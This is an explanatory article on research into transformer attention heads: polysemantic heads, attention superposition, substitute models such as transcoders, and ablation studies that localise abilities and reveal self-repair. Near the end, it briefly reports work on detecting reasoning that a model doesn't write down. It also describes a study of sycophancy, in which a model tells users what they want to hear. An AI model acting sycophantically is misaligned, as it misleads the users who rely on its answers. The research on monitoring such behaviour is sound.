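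After this step, the features closest to "correct answer" were also about relevant content, often in texts unrelated to multiple choice. In the residual stream, these features were nearly at right angles to one another. In the line-width head, the features closest to a feature for years after the same step were all about years. The answer-selection head thus seems to treat many kinds of relevant content alike, while the line-width head seems to keep years separate from its other jobs.

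Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single job, but they looked at only a handful of examples. "Copy whatever is relevant" is also too vague to test against every passage, because almost any useful copying could fit it. Failing to find a counterexample is therefore weak evidence.

The evidence that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small does a single job is stronger, because McDougall and colleagues stated its copy-suppression rule precisely enough to test it on ordinary text.

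A narrow name for a head can therefore mislead in two ways. The line-width head also does unrelated jobs, so removing it to change how a model breaks lines might affect how the model reads dates and long words. The answer-selection head probably does one broader job, but someone relying on its name would expect it to matter only for multiple-choice questions.

### A rule that works in tests but explains only part of the head

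The fourth head, in the middle layers, attends mostly between names of places, people and teams. Some examples didn't fit the initial impression that it links things that belong together. It attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for playing for.

Luger and colleagues wrote sentences in which one item didn't belong. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, although Modrić played for Real Madrid and Messi didn't. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only listed country outside Europe.

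They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one wasn't. An example would be "Lyon, Nice, Osaka, Lille and Paris are all cities in France". In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

The head's weights explain this result. Luger and colleagues subtracted the average query from each country's query and the average key from each city's key, then measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. A country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head's weights turned a positive similarity into a negative one.

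The head lowers the scores of the other cities, so the foreign city doesn't need an especially high score. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression. Suppose "France" gives each of its four cities a score of −3 and Osaka a score of 0. If we ignore the other tokens, softmax gives Osaka 83% of the attention and each French city 4%.

The rule was much harder to recognise in ordinary text. Some of the passages where the head was active weren't about places, and others contained only places from the same region. In a story about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

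This case turned out to fit the rule. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written features about Zambia at "a". The same-set head then attended to "a" because of those features, which is an example of key composition. An attention plot would show only a strange link between two unrelated words.

To check this explanation, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the attention on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the names of 51 other African countries, the median attention was 0.27. The difference between Zambia and the other countries supports the rule, but it doesn't explain why the attention was so much stronger for Ivory Coast than for most of the others.

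The 98% figure measures how well the rule predicts attention in sentences designed to test it. Unlike McDougall and colleagues, who measured how much of a head's work copy suppression explains, Luger and colleagues have no such figure for their rule. They think that same-set suppression is only part of what the head does, even with places.

### How common are heads with several jobs?

Four chosen heads can't show how common polysemantic heads are, but it has become easier to look at many more. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in June, in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, that the website Neuronpedia now has HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, though someone still has to work out what each head is doing.

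In the 2024 paper *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues examined the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. The top ten features were all closely related for only 14 heads, so the researchers concluded that about 90% of the heads probably do at least two different tasks.

The features of head 10.2 suggested that it does two unrelated jobs. It copies a digit from earlier in the text, as when "Image 2/8" is followed later by "Image 5/8", and it predicts the random-looking characters at the end of a web address, such as those after "pic.twitter.com/". Researchers built a set of prompts for each job and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 worsened the predictions most on both sets, which confirmed that it does both jobs.

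The 90% estimate could be too high or too low. If a head has one prominent job and several minor ones, all ten features may come from the prominent one, so Kissane and colleagues regard ten related features as only weak evidence that a head has a single job. But they may also have missed what some features had in common. If a head like Claude's answer-selection head had features for quizzes, film reviews and dialogue, a person looking through them could easily conclude that it had three jobs.

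Some of the labels given to heads in the indirect-object circuit held up fairly well in this survey. All the top features of head 4.11 fit its label as a previous-token head, and eight of the top ten for head 3.0 fit its label as a duplicate-token head. Head 9.9, labelled a name mover, mostly copied names but also did some induction.

The name "S-inhibition head" is only partly accurate, even on the task it came from. These heads are supposed to keep the name movers' attention off John, the giver. Kissane and colleagues examined the signal that passes through head 8.6 to name mover 9.9. If the text begins "When Mary and John", the signal lowers attention to the second name, John. If it begins "When John and Mary", the signal raises attention to the second name, Mary, so the head promotes the right name instead of inhibiting the wrong one.

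Heads with the same label can also behave differently. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, and their features suggested that head 5.1 needs a longer match than head 5.5. On repeated random tokens, head 5.5 gave about 0.7 of its attention to the expected token when only one preceding token matched. Head 5.1 gave it less than 0.3 in that case, but more than 0.7 when at least two tokens matched.

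Kissane and colleagues then took passages of ordinary text that contained a match of at least two tokens, and replaced one token to shorten the match to a single token. Head 5.1's attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. Researchers who tested only long repeated sequences would have seen both heads do the same thing.

In an earlier case study, from 2023, researchers looked more closely at a single polysemantic head, head 1.4 in a four-layer attention-only model. They had noticed that it acted as a previous-token head in one part of a prompt and as an induction head in another. They then examined about five million of its attention patterns, from 5,000 samples of web text and code. The head most often attended to the last few tokens, but many patterns didn't fit any of the researchers' categories.

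They built code prompts for three of the head's behaviours. In each prompt, they made the head attend only to the first token at the position where it should have been doing its job, and counted how often the model still ranked the right token first:

| What the head does | Normal head | Redirected head |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% |
| Attends from an indented new line to an earlier one with a bigger indent | 100% | 4% |
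| Attends to the last few tokens | 100% | 80% |

Redirecting the head at other positions made little difference, so the model relied on the same head for different things at different points in the text. The researchers suspect this happens because sharing a head saves parameters, but they couldn't work out how the head switches between its jobs.

### Naming parts of a head instead

In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to giving each head one name, partly because it can hide the head's other jobs. They used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrices into directions, as Merullo and colleagues had done for the indirect-object circuit, and an automated method to describe what activates the most important ones.

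In head 25 of layer 11 in Llama 3.2-1B, one pair of directions matches words about festivals with words for months, holidays and seasonal events. The head can therefore attend from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween" and add the Halloween meaning to "pumpkin". When Cho and colleagues removed this pair of directions, that attention weakened. They associate other directions in the same head with "position localization", so a label based on festivals would describe only part of what the head does.

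Smaller parts aren't necessarily easier to name correctly. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction may also have several meanings, and that the automated method can produce plausible descriptions even for random directions. Many of the directions they tested scored zero, meaning that the description did not help predict which texts would activate the direction.

Very broad labels may be more reliable. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) reports that in two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, a small set of heads, mostly in later layers, retrieved information from far back in the text, and did so very consistently across inputs. But this label describes how far back a head can find information, not what it looks for or does with it, so a head could keep the label on every text while doing several unrelated jobs.

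## Can one job be spread over several heads?

A polysemantic head may do each of its jobs entirely by itself, so someone who studies the head on enough text can find them all. In attention superposition, several heads each do part of one job while also doing other jobs. This is harder to see because each head's attention pattern is a mixture of the patterns for its different jobs.

An invented example needs only two heads. Suppose the model has two jobs to do at the current position, and each is a weighted average over the same two earlier tokens. Job A needs weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and job B needs 0.6 and 0.4. The jobs use separate directions in the residual stream, so a head's OV circuit can pass on A's information at one strength and B's at another:

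| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1's attention | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Head 2's attention | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Job A: 0.75 × head 1 + 0.25 × head 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Job B: 0.25 × head 1 + 0.75 × head 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Both totals are exactly right, although neither head's attention matches either job. Two heads that each did one job would produce the same output, so we can't tell from the model's behaviour which arrangement it uses.

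### More jobs than heads

Superposition could also let a layer do more jobs than it has heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model of this. The researchers invented five attention jobs, each with its own attention pattern and OV weights, and trained a model to reproduce their combined output with two heads. The model learned how much of each job to put into each head. If $A_k$ is the attention pattern of job $k$, $V_k$ is its OV weights, and $m_k$ is the pair of numbers that sets its share in the two heads, the heads together compute

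$$\sum_{k}\sum_{l}\,(m_k \cdot m_l)\; A_k V_l$$

The terms with $k = l$ are the five jobs. The other terms are errors, in which the model applies one job's OV weights at the places where another job attends. An error disappears if $m_k$ and $m_l$ are at right angles, but five vectors with two entries each can't all be at right angles to one another.

The toy model packed the five jobs into two heads, but mainly when the OV weights were sparse, so that each job involved only a few numbers in the residual stream. The researchers gave it the five attention patterns ready-made and let it mix them freely. A real head has to produce its own pattern through softmax, so the result shows that packing can be useful, but not that language models do it.

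An earlier example from Anthropic turned out to be less clear. Recall the head that couldn't handle both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", because its OV circuit had no access to the current token. It would seem that each further phrase starting with "keep" needs another head. Anthropic's researchers had trained a small model on many phrases of this type and described the result as attention superposition. Then Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explained how two heads can handle a large number of such phrases without error:

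| Text so far | Head 1 | Head 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | "mind" +4 | nothing | "mind" +4 |
| keep … at | "bay" +4 | nothing | "bay" +4 |
| in, with no "keep" | "mind" +4 | "mind" −4 | 0 |

Head 1 attends to the current token and always promotes its phrase. If "keep" is present, head 2 attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, head 2 attends to the current token and cancels head 1. (The numbers are invented.) The researchers were then no longer sure that "superposition" was the right word. There are far more jobs than heads if each phrase counts as a job, but only two jobs for two heads if the jobs are "promote the phrase" and "cancel it unless 'keep' appeared". The trained models divided the work less cleanly, with each head taking some of the phrases.

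### Addition with two, three or four heads

Studying tasks whose steps we know helps avoid this confusion. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained one-layer models to add two five-digit numbers. Training covered 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions. The models output the answer from left to right, so they have to predict the thousands digit before the hundreds, tens or units.

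With three heads, each head reads a different column. For 23451 + 14562 = 38013, the model gets the thousands digit like this:

| Head | Column | What it passes on | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tens | Whether there is a carry | 5 + 6 = 11, so yes |
| 2 | Hundreds | Whether there is a carry, a sum of 9, or neither | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| 3 | Thousands | The last digit of the sum | 3 + 4 = 7 |

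The carry from the tens turns the 9 in the hundreds into a 10, which adds 1 to the 7 and gives 8. The heads supply 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 possible combinations, and Quirke and Barez think the MLP layer has memorised the right digit for each, though they didn't test this. Replacing head 3's output with its average raised the loss on questions without carries from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to head 1 or head 2 raised it only to 0.08, as we would expect if those two heads handle carries. The model does badly on sums like 445 + 555, where a carry has to pass through two columns that each sum to 9, because the three heads don't attend far enough to the right.

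Models with two or four heads also learned to add. With two heads, a single head attended to several pairs of digits at once, which suggests it was doing more than one of these jobs. With four heads, two had the same attention pattern, and ablating either one raised the loss, so they seem to have split one job. Models can do this easily because they sum the outputs of their heads, so two heads can each write half of what one would have written.

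Quirke and Barez chose the three-head model for their main analysis because its heads were the easiest to interpret. Nobody chooses the number of heads in a language model to match its jobs, so we shouldn't expect the same tidy division there.

### Regression with a positive and a negative head

In some tasks, splitting a job across heads lets the model do something one head can't. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, gave one-layer models a prompt with $L$ examples of a linear rule, each with an input $x_\ell$ and an output $y_\ell$, followed by a new input $x_q$. The models had to predict its output.

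Two-head models learned one head that gives more attention to examples similar to $x_q$ and adds their outputs, and another that gives more attention to dissimilar examples and subtracts theirs. The attention scores are small, and for small scores softmax is nearly linear. If $\bar{x}$ is the average input, $\omega$ sets how strongly similarity affects attention, and $\mu$ sets how much each head writes, the sum of the two heads is roughly

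$$\frac{\mu}{L}\sum_{\ell}\left[1+\omega\,(x_\ell-\bar{x})^{\top}x_q\right]y_\ell \;-\; \frac{\mu}{L}\sum_{\ell}\left[1-\omega\,(x_\ell-\bar{x})^{\top}x_q\right]y_\ell \;=\; \frac{2\mu\omega}{L}\sum_{\ell}(x_\ell-\bar{x})^{\top}x_q\,y_\ell$$

The 1s cancel, leaving something close to the prediction we would get by fitting a linear rule to the examples with one step of gradient descent. Either head on its own writes mostly the average output of the examples, which doesn't depend on $x_q$. He, Pan and colleagues prove that the pair predicts better than a single head can. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) points out that two heads can cancel like this exactly if softmax is replaced by ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, because ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) = *x*.

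The two regression heads split one job but have no other jobs, so this isn't superposition. When the prompt contained several regression tasks, models with more heads than tasks used different heads for different tasks. Superposition appeared in models with more tasks than heads, but fewer than twice as many, where individual heads handled several tasks at once.

### Independent computations that share heads

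Whether jobs share heads depends on more than how many heads are available. If every token in a sequence records both the weather and the colour of a traffic light, and neither affects the other, a model has to keep two separate estimates up to date to predict the next token. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers trained on sequences with several hidden parts keep the estimate for each part in its own set of directions in the residual stream, at right angles to the others.

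The 2026 paper *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* finds that a model need not use a separate head for each part of an update. It tests this on sequences for which the correct update can be worked out mathematically. Some heads handled one part alone, some shared one part with other heads, and some contributed to several parts. The arrangement depended on the number of heads, the statistics of the sequence and the course of training.

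The reason is the one in the table of jobs A and B. The task fixes only the total that reaches each estimate, and many combinations of heads give the same total. The paper therefore proposes a measure called effective subspace attention, which adds up the heads' attention patterns after weighting each by how strongly its OV circuit writes to the directions in question. In simplified form, for part $f$,

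$$A^{f}_{ij} = \sum_{h} c_{h,f}\, A^{h}_{ij}$$

where $c_{h,f}$ is the strength with which head $h$ passes on information about $f$. For job A, the strengths were 0.75 and 0.25. In the trained models, this total could match the theoretical prediction even when the individual attention patterns looked meaningless.

### Letting a feature use any mix of heads

Because nobody can write down the correct computation for a large language model in advance, researchers train a substitute attention layer made of simpler parts and study how those parts relate to the original heads.

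In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, described a substitute called a multi-token transcoder. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder, like that of a sparse autoencoder, works out which features are active at each token before the layer.
2. Each feature has a fixed set of weights, one per head. The transcoder mixes the heads' attention patterns in those proportions and uses the result to move the feature to later tokens.
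3. A decoder turns the features that arrive at a token into a prediction of the layer's output there.

A feature for job A would have weights of 0.75 and 0.25 in the second step. Training rewards the transcoder for matching the original layer while keeping few features active.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features were easy to understand, including one that attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. The features for induction relied mostly on known induction heads. The researchers then trained a version where each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. A job split between two heads would need two features in the restricted version but only one in the original,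 so the simplest interpretation is that many jobs use a few heads each. Jermyn and colleagues call this moderate evidence for attention superposition, and ask readers to treat the results like something a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

They also looked for jobs spread across layers by training sparse autoencoders on the value vectors in layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads. One autoencoder for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones at the same error, so heads in the two layers evidently carry much of the same information. They may still do different jobs, because a head in layer 10 could use that information for something else.

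### Replacing twelve heads with six thousand

A transcoder reuses the original heads' attention patterns, so it can't be used to explain where those patterns come from. Jermyn and colleagues had first tried to train a substitute layer with many simple heads of its own, but ran into training problems they couldn't solve. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) got a similar idea to work in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*.

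Their method, low-rank sparse attention, replaces the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 units. Each unit has an attention pattern but reads only one direction and writes only one. At each token, the method keeps only the 64 units with the largest outputs. Units with short queries and keys worked badly, so each group of 64 units shares full-sized ones. He, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this sharing makes it less clear whether each unit can be understood separately.

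Many of the units are narrow versions of familiar heads. There are separate induction units for "you", for last names and for Italian text. In a version for Llama-3.1-8B, six units fetch the numbers in "36+62=", three for each number. The three for the first number respond to numbers from 27 to 43, numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and 36 is the only number that fits all three.

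To relate the units to the original heads, the researchers estimated how much each head contributed to each unit, and counted how many heads it took to account for 90% of the unit. They give two figures for the result. The main text puts the share of units spread over several heads at about 25%, while the appendix implies about half:

| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| One | about 1/2 |
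| Two | about 1/4 |
| Three | about 1/8 |
| More than three | about 1/8 |

By either figure, spreading is common in this small model, and so are units that come mainly from one head.

### Could the method create the spreading?

Both substitutes are approximations, and how they are built affects the results. Training penalises the transcoder for active features but not for the number of heads each feature uses, so the transcoder will use extra heads whenever they reduce the error even slightly.

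Low-rank sparse attention has a different bias, because each of its units writes only one direction. An ordinary induction head can copy almost any token, which takes many directions, so the method has to split that job across units whether or not the model treats the pieces separately. The unit for "you" comes about equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7, which both do induction. The two heads might share the work of copying "you", or they might do induction under different conditions, like the two heads in GPT-2 small that need matches of different lengths. In the second case, the method might have merged them because they write the same thing. The unit would have a count of two heads either way, so the count doesn't distinguish these explanations.

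Finding units that make sense to a person isn't enough to show whether a job is spread over several heads. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders, and even causal tests, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistical methods appeared to show social emotions in a dead fish. The choice of method can also change how widely a computation seems to be spread. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that one method for tracing circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections as another to reproduce a model's behaviour about equally well.

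In October 2026, Cammarata made a broader version of this objection in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition in neurons, and that they should study a network's own parts instead of a trained substitute. For example, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he claims that a neuron known for responding to both cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both. The same article reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. The essay concerns neurons rather than heads, but Anthropic's "keep" example shows that the same mistake is possible with heads.

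These objections don't apply to the regression models or the sequences with independent parts, where researchers knew the right computation and still found heads sharing it. The "Aunt Sally" completion that Kamath and colleagues studied also depended on many heads, though some may have been backups. So one job can be spread over several heads, but the figures for language models could be well off. To check them, researchers could build a model in which every job sits in one head, run both methods on it, and see how much spreading they show.

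### What could replace the head as the unit?

Each method suggests a different unit. A transcoder feature describes what information moves, between which tokens and through which heads, but not why the heads attend there. A low-rank unit has a simple output, but may be only a fragment of a job. Effective subspace attention keeps the original heads and adds up their work for one set of directions. This total stays the same however the heads divide the job, so it would be the same for the three-head and four-head addition models if they do the same computation. But researchers need to know which directions to examine, and in a language model they have to discover them first.

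The right unit may also vary in size. Jermyn and colleagues grouped transcoder features that used nearly the same mix of heads. The features in a group therefore had the same attention pattern, but they moved different information. Group sizes varied smoothly. If attention jobs were either very narrow, like a skip-trigram, or very broad, like copying any token, there would have been many small groups, a few large ones and little in between. So whether a component counts as narrow depends partly on where the researcher draws its boundary.

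Some of the researchers best placed to answer this question have turned to other work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away over the past year from trying to fully explain models by breaking them into components. The team now focuses more on work that could help AI safety within about 18 months, such as detecting reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

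How the heads divide a job may not matter for monitoring a model. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies three forms of sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. For the form with the most compact representation, adding a few directions to the residual stream reproduced nearly all of the behaviour, even though the model computed it using only heads that also served the other two forms.

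## If removing a few heads destroys an ability, is the ability in those heads?

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B model normally solves 82.6% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K test. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing five of the model's 784 heads cut that score to 22.1%, while its average on four tests of general knowledge and language fell by only one point. This shows that the model relies on those five heads to solve many of the maths problems, but it doesn't establish that its mathematical ability sits in them.

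### Finding the heads that a task needs

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. Choosing five of them one at a time, trying every candidate at each step, means running the whole test about 5,120 times. Bair and colleagues instead removed random sets of heads and used the scores to work out which heads mattered. For GSM8K, they removed about 20 heads at a time, and 100 runs were enough.

Suppose the intact model scores 80%. In two of the runs it scores 45%, and in all the others it stays close to 80%. If the two bad runs have only one missing head in common, that head is the likely cause. A regression makes this comparison for all the heads at once by fitting

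$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\, x_j + \varepsilon_i$$

where $y_i$ is the score in run $i$, $\beta_0$ is the score with no heads missing, $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if head $j$ was missing in run $i$ and 0 otherwise, $x_j$ is the change that removing head $j$ causes, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever remains unexplained. With 1,024 unknowns and only 100 scores, countless solutions fit. Bair and colleagues used a method called Lasso, which penalises the total size of the $x_j$ and so favours solutions in which most of them are zero. They then removed the five heads with the most negative values and ran the full tests.

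They did this in six models for four abilities. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Heads | Maths | Coding | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | −23 | −7 | −73 | −33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | −41 | −10 | −36 | −20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | −41 | −12 | −80 | −18 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 576 | −32 | −49 | −22 | −17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | −61 | −35 | −61 | −28 |
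| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1,920 | −23 | −36 | −33 | −30 |

The swearing figures are the least reliable, because they come from counting swear words in the answers to just 12 prompts. In every case, the average on the four general tests fell by less than 4 points. The table doesn't consistently support Bair and colleagues' conclusion that larger models concentrate their abilities more. Qwen 14B lost about half its original maths score, while the smaller Qwen 7B lost almost three quarters.

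Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K score by only 6 points. Removing the heads that the search found using GSM8K also cut the model's score on a separate test of bare arithmetic from 85% to 25%, so those heads evidently do more than handle the wording of one dataset. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, removing the GSM8K heads cut the GSM8K score from 33% to 10% but the arithmetic score only from 52% to 50%, so calling them "maths heads" would be misleading in that model.

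### Necessary, but not sufficient

If you take the right fuse out of a car, the headlights go off and everything else keeps working. The fuse is necessary for the headlights but not sufficient, because they also need a battery and bulbs.

Bair and colleagues describe their heads in the same terms. In preliminary experiments, they kept the heads they had chosen for a task and removed most of the others, and the model did the task quite badly. This isn't surprising, since the model had also lost the heads it needs to read the question. The result shows that the chosen heads aren't a self-contained circuit, but it doesn't show what they contribute.

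We have a better idea of what two of the maths heads in Llama 3.1 8B do. Removing only heads 16.21 and 15.13 lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points, most of the total loss. Earlier research, cited by Bair and colleagues, had found that head 16.21 tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and head 15.13 to the second. In "36+62=", head 16.21 would collect the 36 and head 15.13 the 62. A model that can't bring the two numbers together can't add them, even if the addition happens in another part of the model.

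The name of a test can be a misleading guide to what a head does. When Bair and colleagues removed head 0.14, in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 60% to 24%. Its scores on multiple-choice tests of hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity also fell to around 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Its scores barely changed on GSM8K and on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. It would be strange for a single head to hold the model's knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security but not its school science, and Bair and colleagues think the head deals with the format of the questions. Someone who had tested only biology could have wrongly concluded that the head stores biology knowledge.

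### Do the heads matter only for that task?

Some heads are necessary for almost everything. When Bair and colleagues removed head 1.29 from Llama 3.1 8B, the model's GSM8K score fell from 78.5% to 1.2%, and its scores on both coding tests fell to zero. On maths problems, it often repeated one sentence over and over. On one of the coding tests, it answered every question with the same function for checking whether a number is prime. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal heads and found them in five of the six models, always in the first two layers.

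The researchers left out the universal heads when they chose five heads for each task. This was reasonable, because they were looking for heads that matter for one task in particular. But their main results therefore cover only part of what each task needs. If we located an ability wherever removal does the most damage, we would have to place mathematics, coding and much of the model's general ability in head 1.29.

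Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, kept the shared components in and got a very different result. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, finding the indirect object, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every head and MLP layer affected the answer and selected the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples.

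On most tasks, ablating the task's circuit did more damage than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP layers. Li and Subramani also ablated the circuits of the other five tasks and compared the damage. For example, if ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 58 on average, the specificity gap is 2 points.

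They ran everything with two methods of estimating a component's effect, and also built circuits out of single neurons in the MLP layers:

| | Heads and whole MLP layers | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 89% or 78% | 4% or 5% |
| Specificity gap, in points | 0.7 or 5.4 | 29 or 27 |

When circuits were made of heads and MLP layers, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task nearly as much as ablating its own. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied so much between examples that they hardly described a task as a whole. The two circuit-finding methods also disagreed about which components belong in a circuit. One method's circuits for two different tasks had more in common than the two methods' circuits for the same task.

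Differences in what the two studies removed help reconcile their results. Bair and colleagues removed five heads and no MLP layers. Llama 3.2 3B, which both studies used, has 700 heads and MLP layers, so Li and Subramani's top 10% for each example is 70 components. MLP layers made up only 4% of that model's components but as much as 41% of a circuit. In the two Gemma models, one of the methods produced circuits that were more than 90% MLP layers. All six circuits in Llama 3.2 3B shared 14 MLP layers and three heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the start of the text, and the other two attended to the important words in the prompt, whatever the task. Ablating a circuit full of such components would harm almost any task, much as removing a universal head does.

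The studies also checked for side effects differently. In all four of Bair and colleagues' general tests, the model chooses between given answers, while in the coding tests it has to write a program. A head that helps with any long, structured writing could therefore look like a coding head. This difference in format is less of a worry for the maths heads, because the arithmetic test is also multiple-choice and its score still collapsed. Bair and colleagues' detailed results don't show whether removing the coding heads also harms maths, or whether removing the maths heads harms coding.

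Both studies found that arithmetic depends on components of its own. Li and Subramani separated the components shared by two tasks' circuits from those found in only one of them. For most tasks, ablating the unshared components harmed other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit contained them. The exception was addition, where ablating the unshared components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

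Even tasks with few heads in common can depend on each other. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models that process images and text on finding objects in a picture and on judging the objects' relative positions. The most important heads for the two tasks were mostly different, but removing those for finding objects also made the models much worse at judging positions, probably because a model has to find two objects before it can tell which is on the left.

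### Self-repair

It is possible to read too much into the damage caused by removing a head. Removing a head can also do surprisingly little damage, because later parts of the model make up for the loss.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than it had before the replacement. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle of the model, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

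Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the change in that logit when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. If the head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Ablation alone would therefore underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

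The amount of repair varied from token to token, from none to enough that the logit of the correct answer ended up higher than before. Rushing and Nanda also say that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to be repaired, though they didn't test this systematically.

Several mechanisms contribute, including true replacement. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup name movers copy the right name if the usual heads are missing. Rushing and Nanda found that these backup heads also copy names in ordinary text when the usual heads are intact.

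A model can also partly compensate for a removed head because later neurons stop counteracting it. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons often accounted for much of the repair in this way, with different neurons on different prompts.

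The third is a side effect of normalisation, which rescales the final residual stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream a little shorter, so normalisation scales everything else up. If the correct token has a logit of 10 and the head supplies 0.5 of it, removing the head should leave 9.5. If normalisation scales that up by 2%, the logit becomes 9.69, which recovers almost 40% of the loss even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

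The model has a backup component that can take over only in the first case. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that researchers have sometimes mistaken the second case for the first. It examines seven heads whose behaviour on the indirect-object task could look like repair, and finds that all seven were already working against the answer in the intact model. Both effects can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, backup heads contributed more and more, while the heads that suppress copying weakened and had almost stopped suppressing it by the tenth removal.

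Backup heads are hard to find by removing one head at a time, because they do little until another head is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 small by importance and checks where the eight known backup name movers fall. When it ranks heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, a backup head comes above another head 60% of the time, not much better than chance. When it ranks them by how much more each one matters after the main name movers are removed, a backup head comes above another head 94% of the time.

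The regression that Bair and colleagues used has a similar limitation, because it assumes that the effects of removing heads add up. If two heads can each do the same job alone, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, but removing both might lower it by 30 points. In their GSM8K search on Llama 3.1 8B, each head was missing from only about two of the 100 runs. The chance that both heads were missing from the same run is about 4%, so the search would almost certainly overlook them. The heads it finds are likely to be those without a good backup, which may not be the ones that contribute most to the ability.

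Self-repair may also help explain why, in 2019, two teams, led by Elena Voita and Paul Michel, could remove many heads from a trained transformer with little loss in performance. Voita's team concluded that a few specialised heads contribute most to the model's performance. But if other heads can compensate for a missing one, a head that can be removed with little loss may still have been doing something useful.

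### When removing heads raises the score

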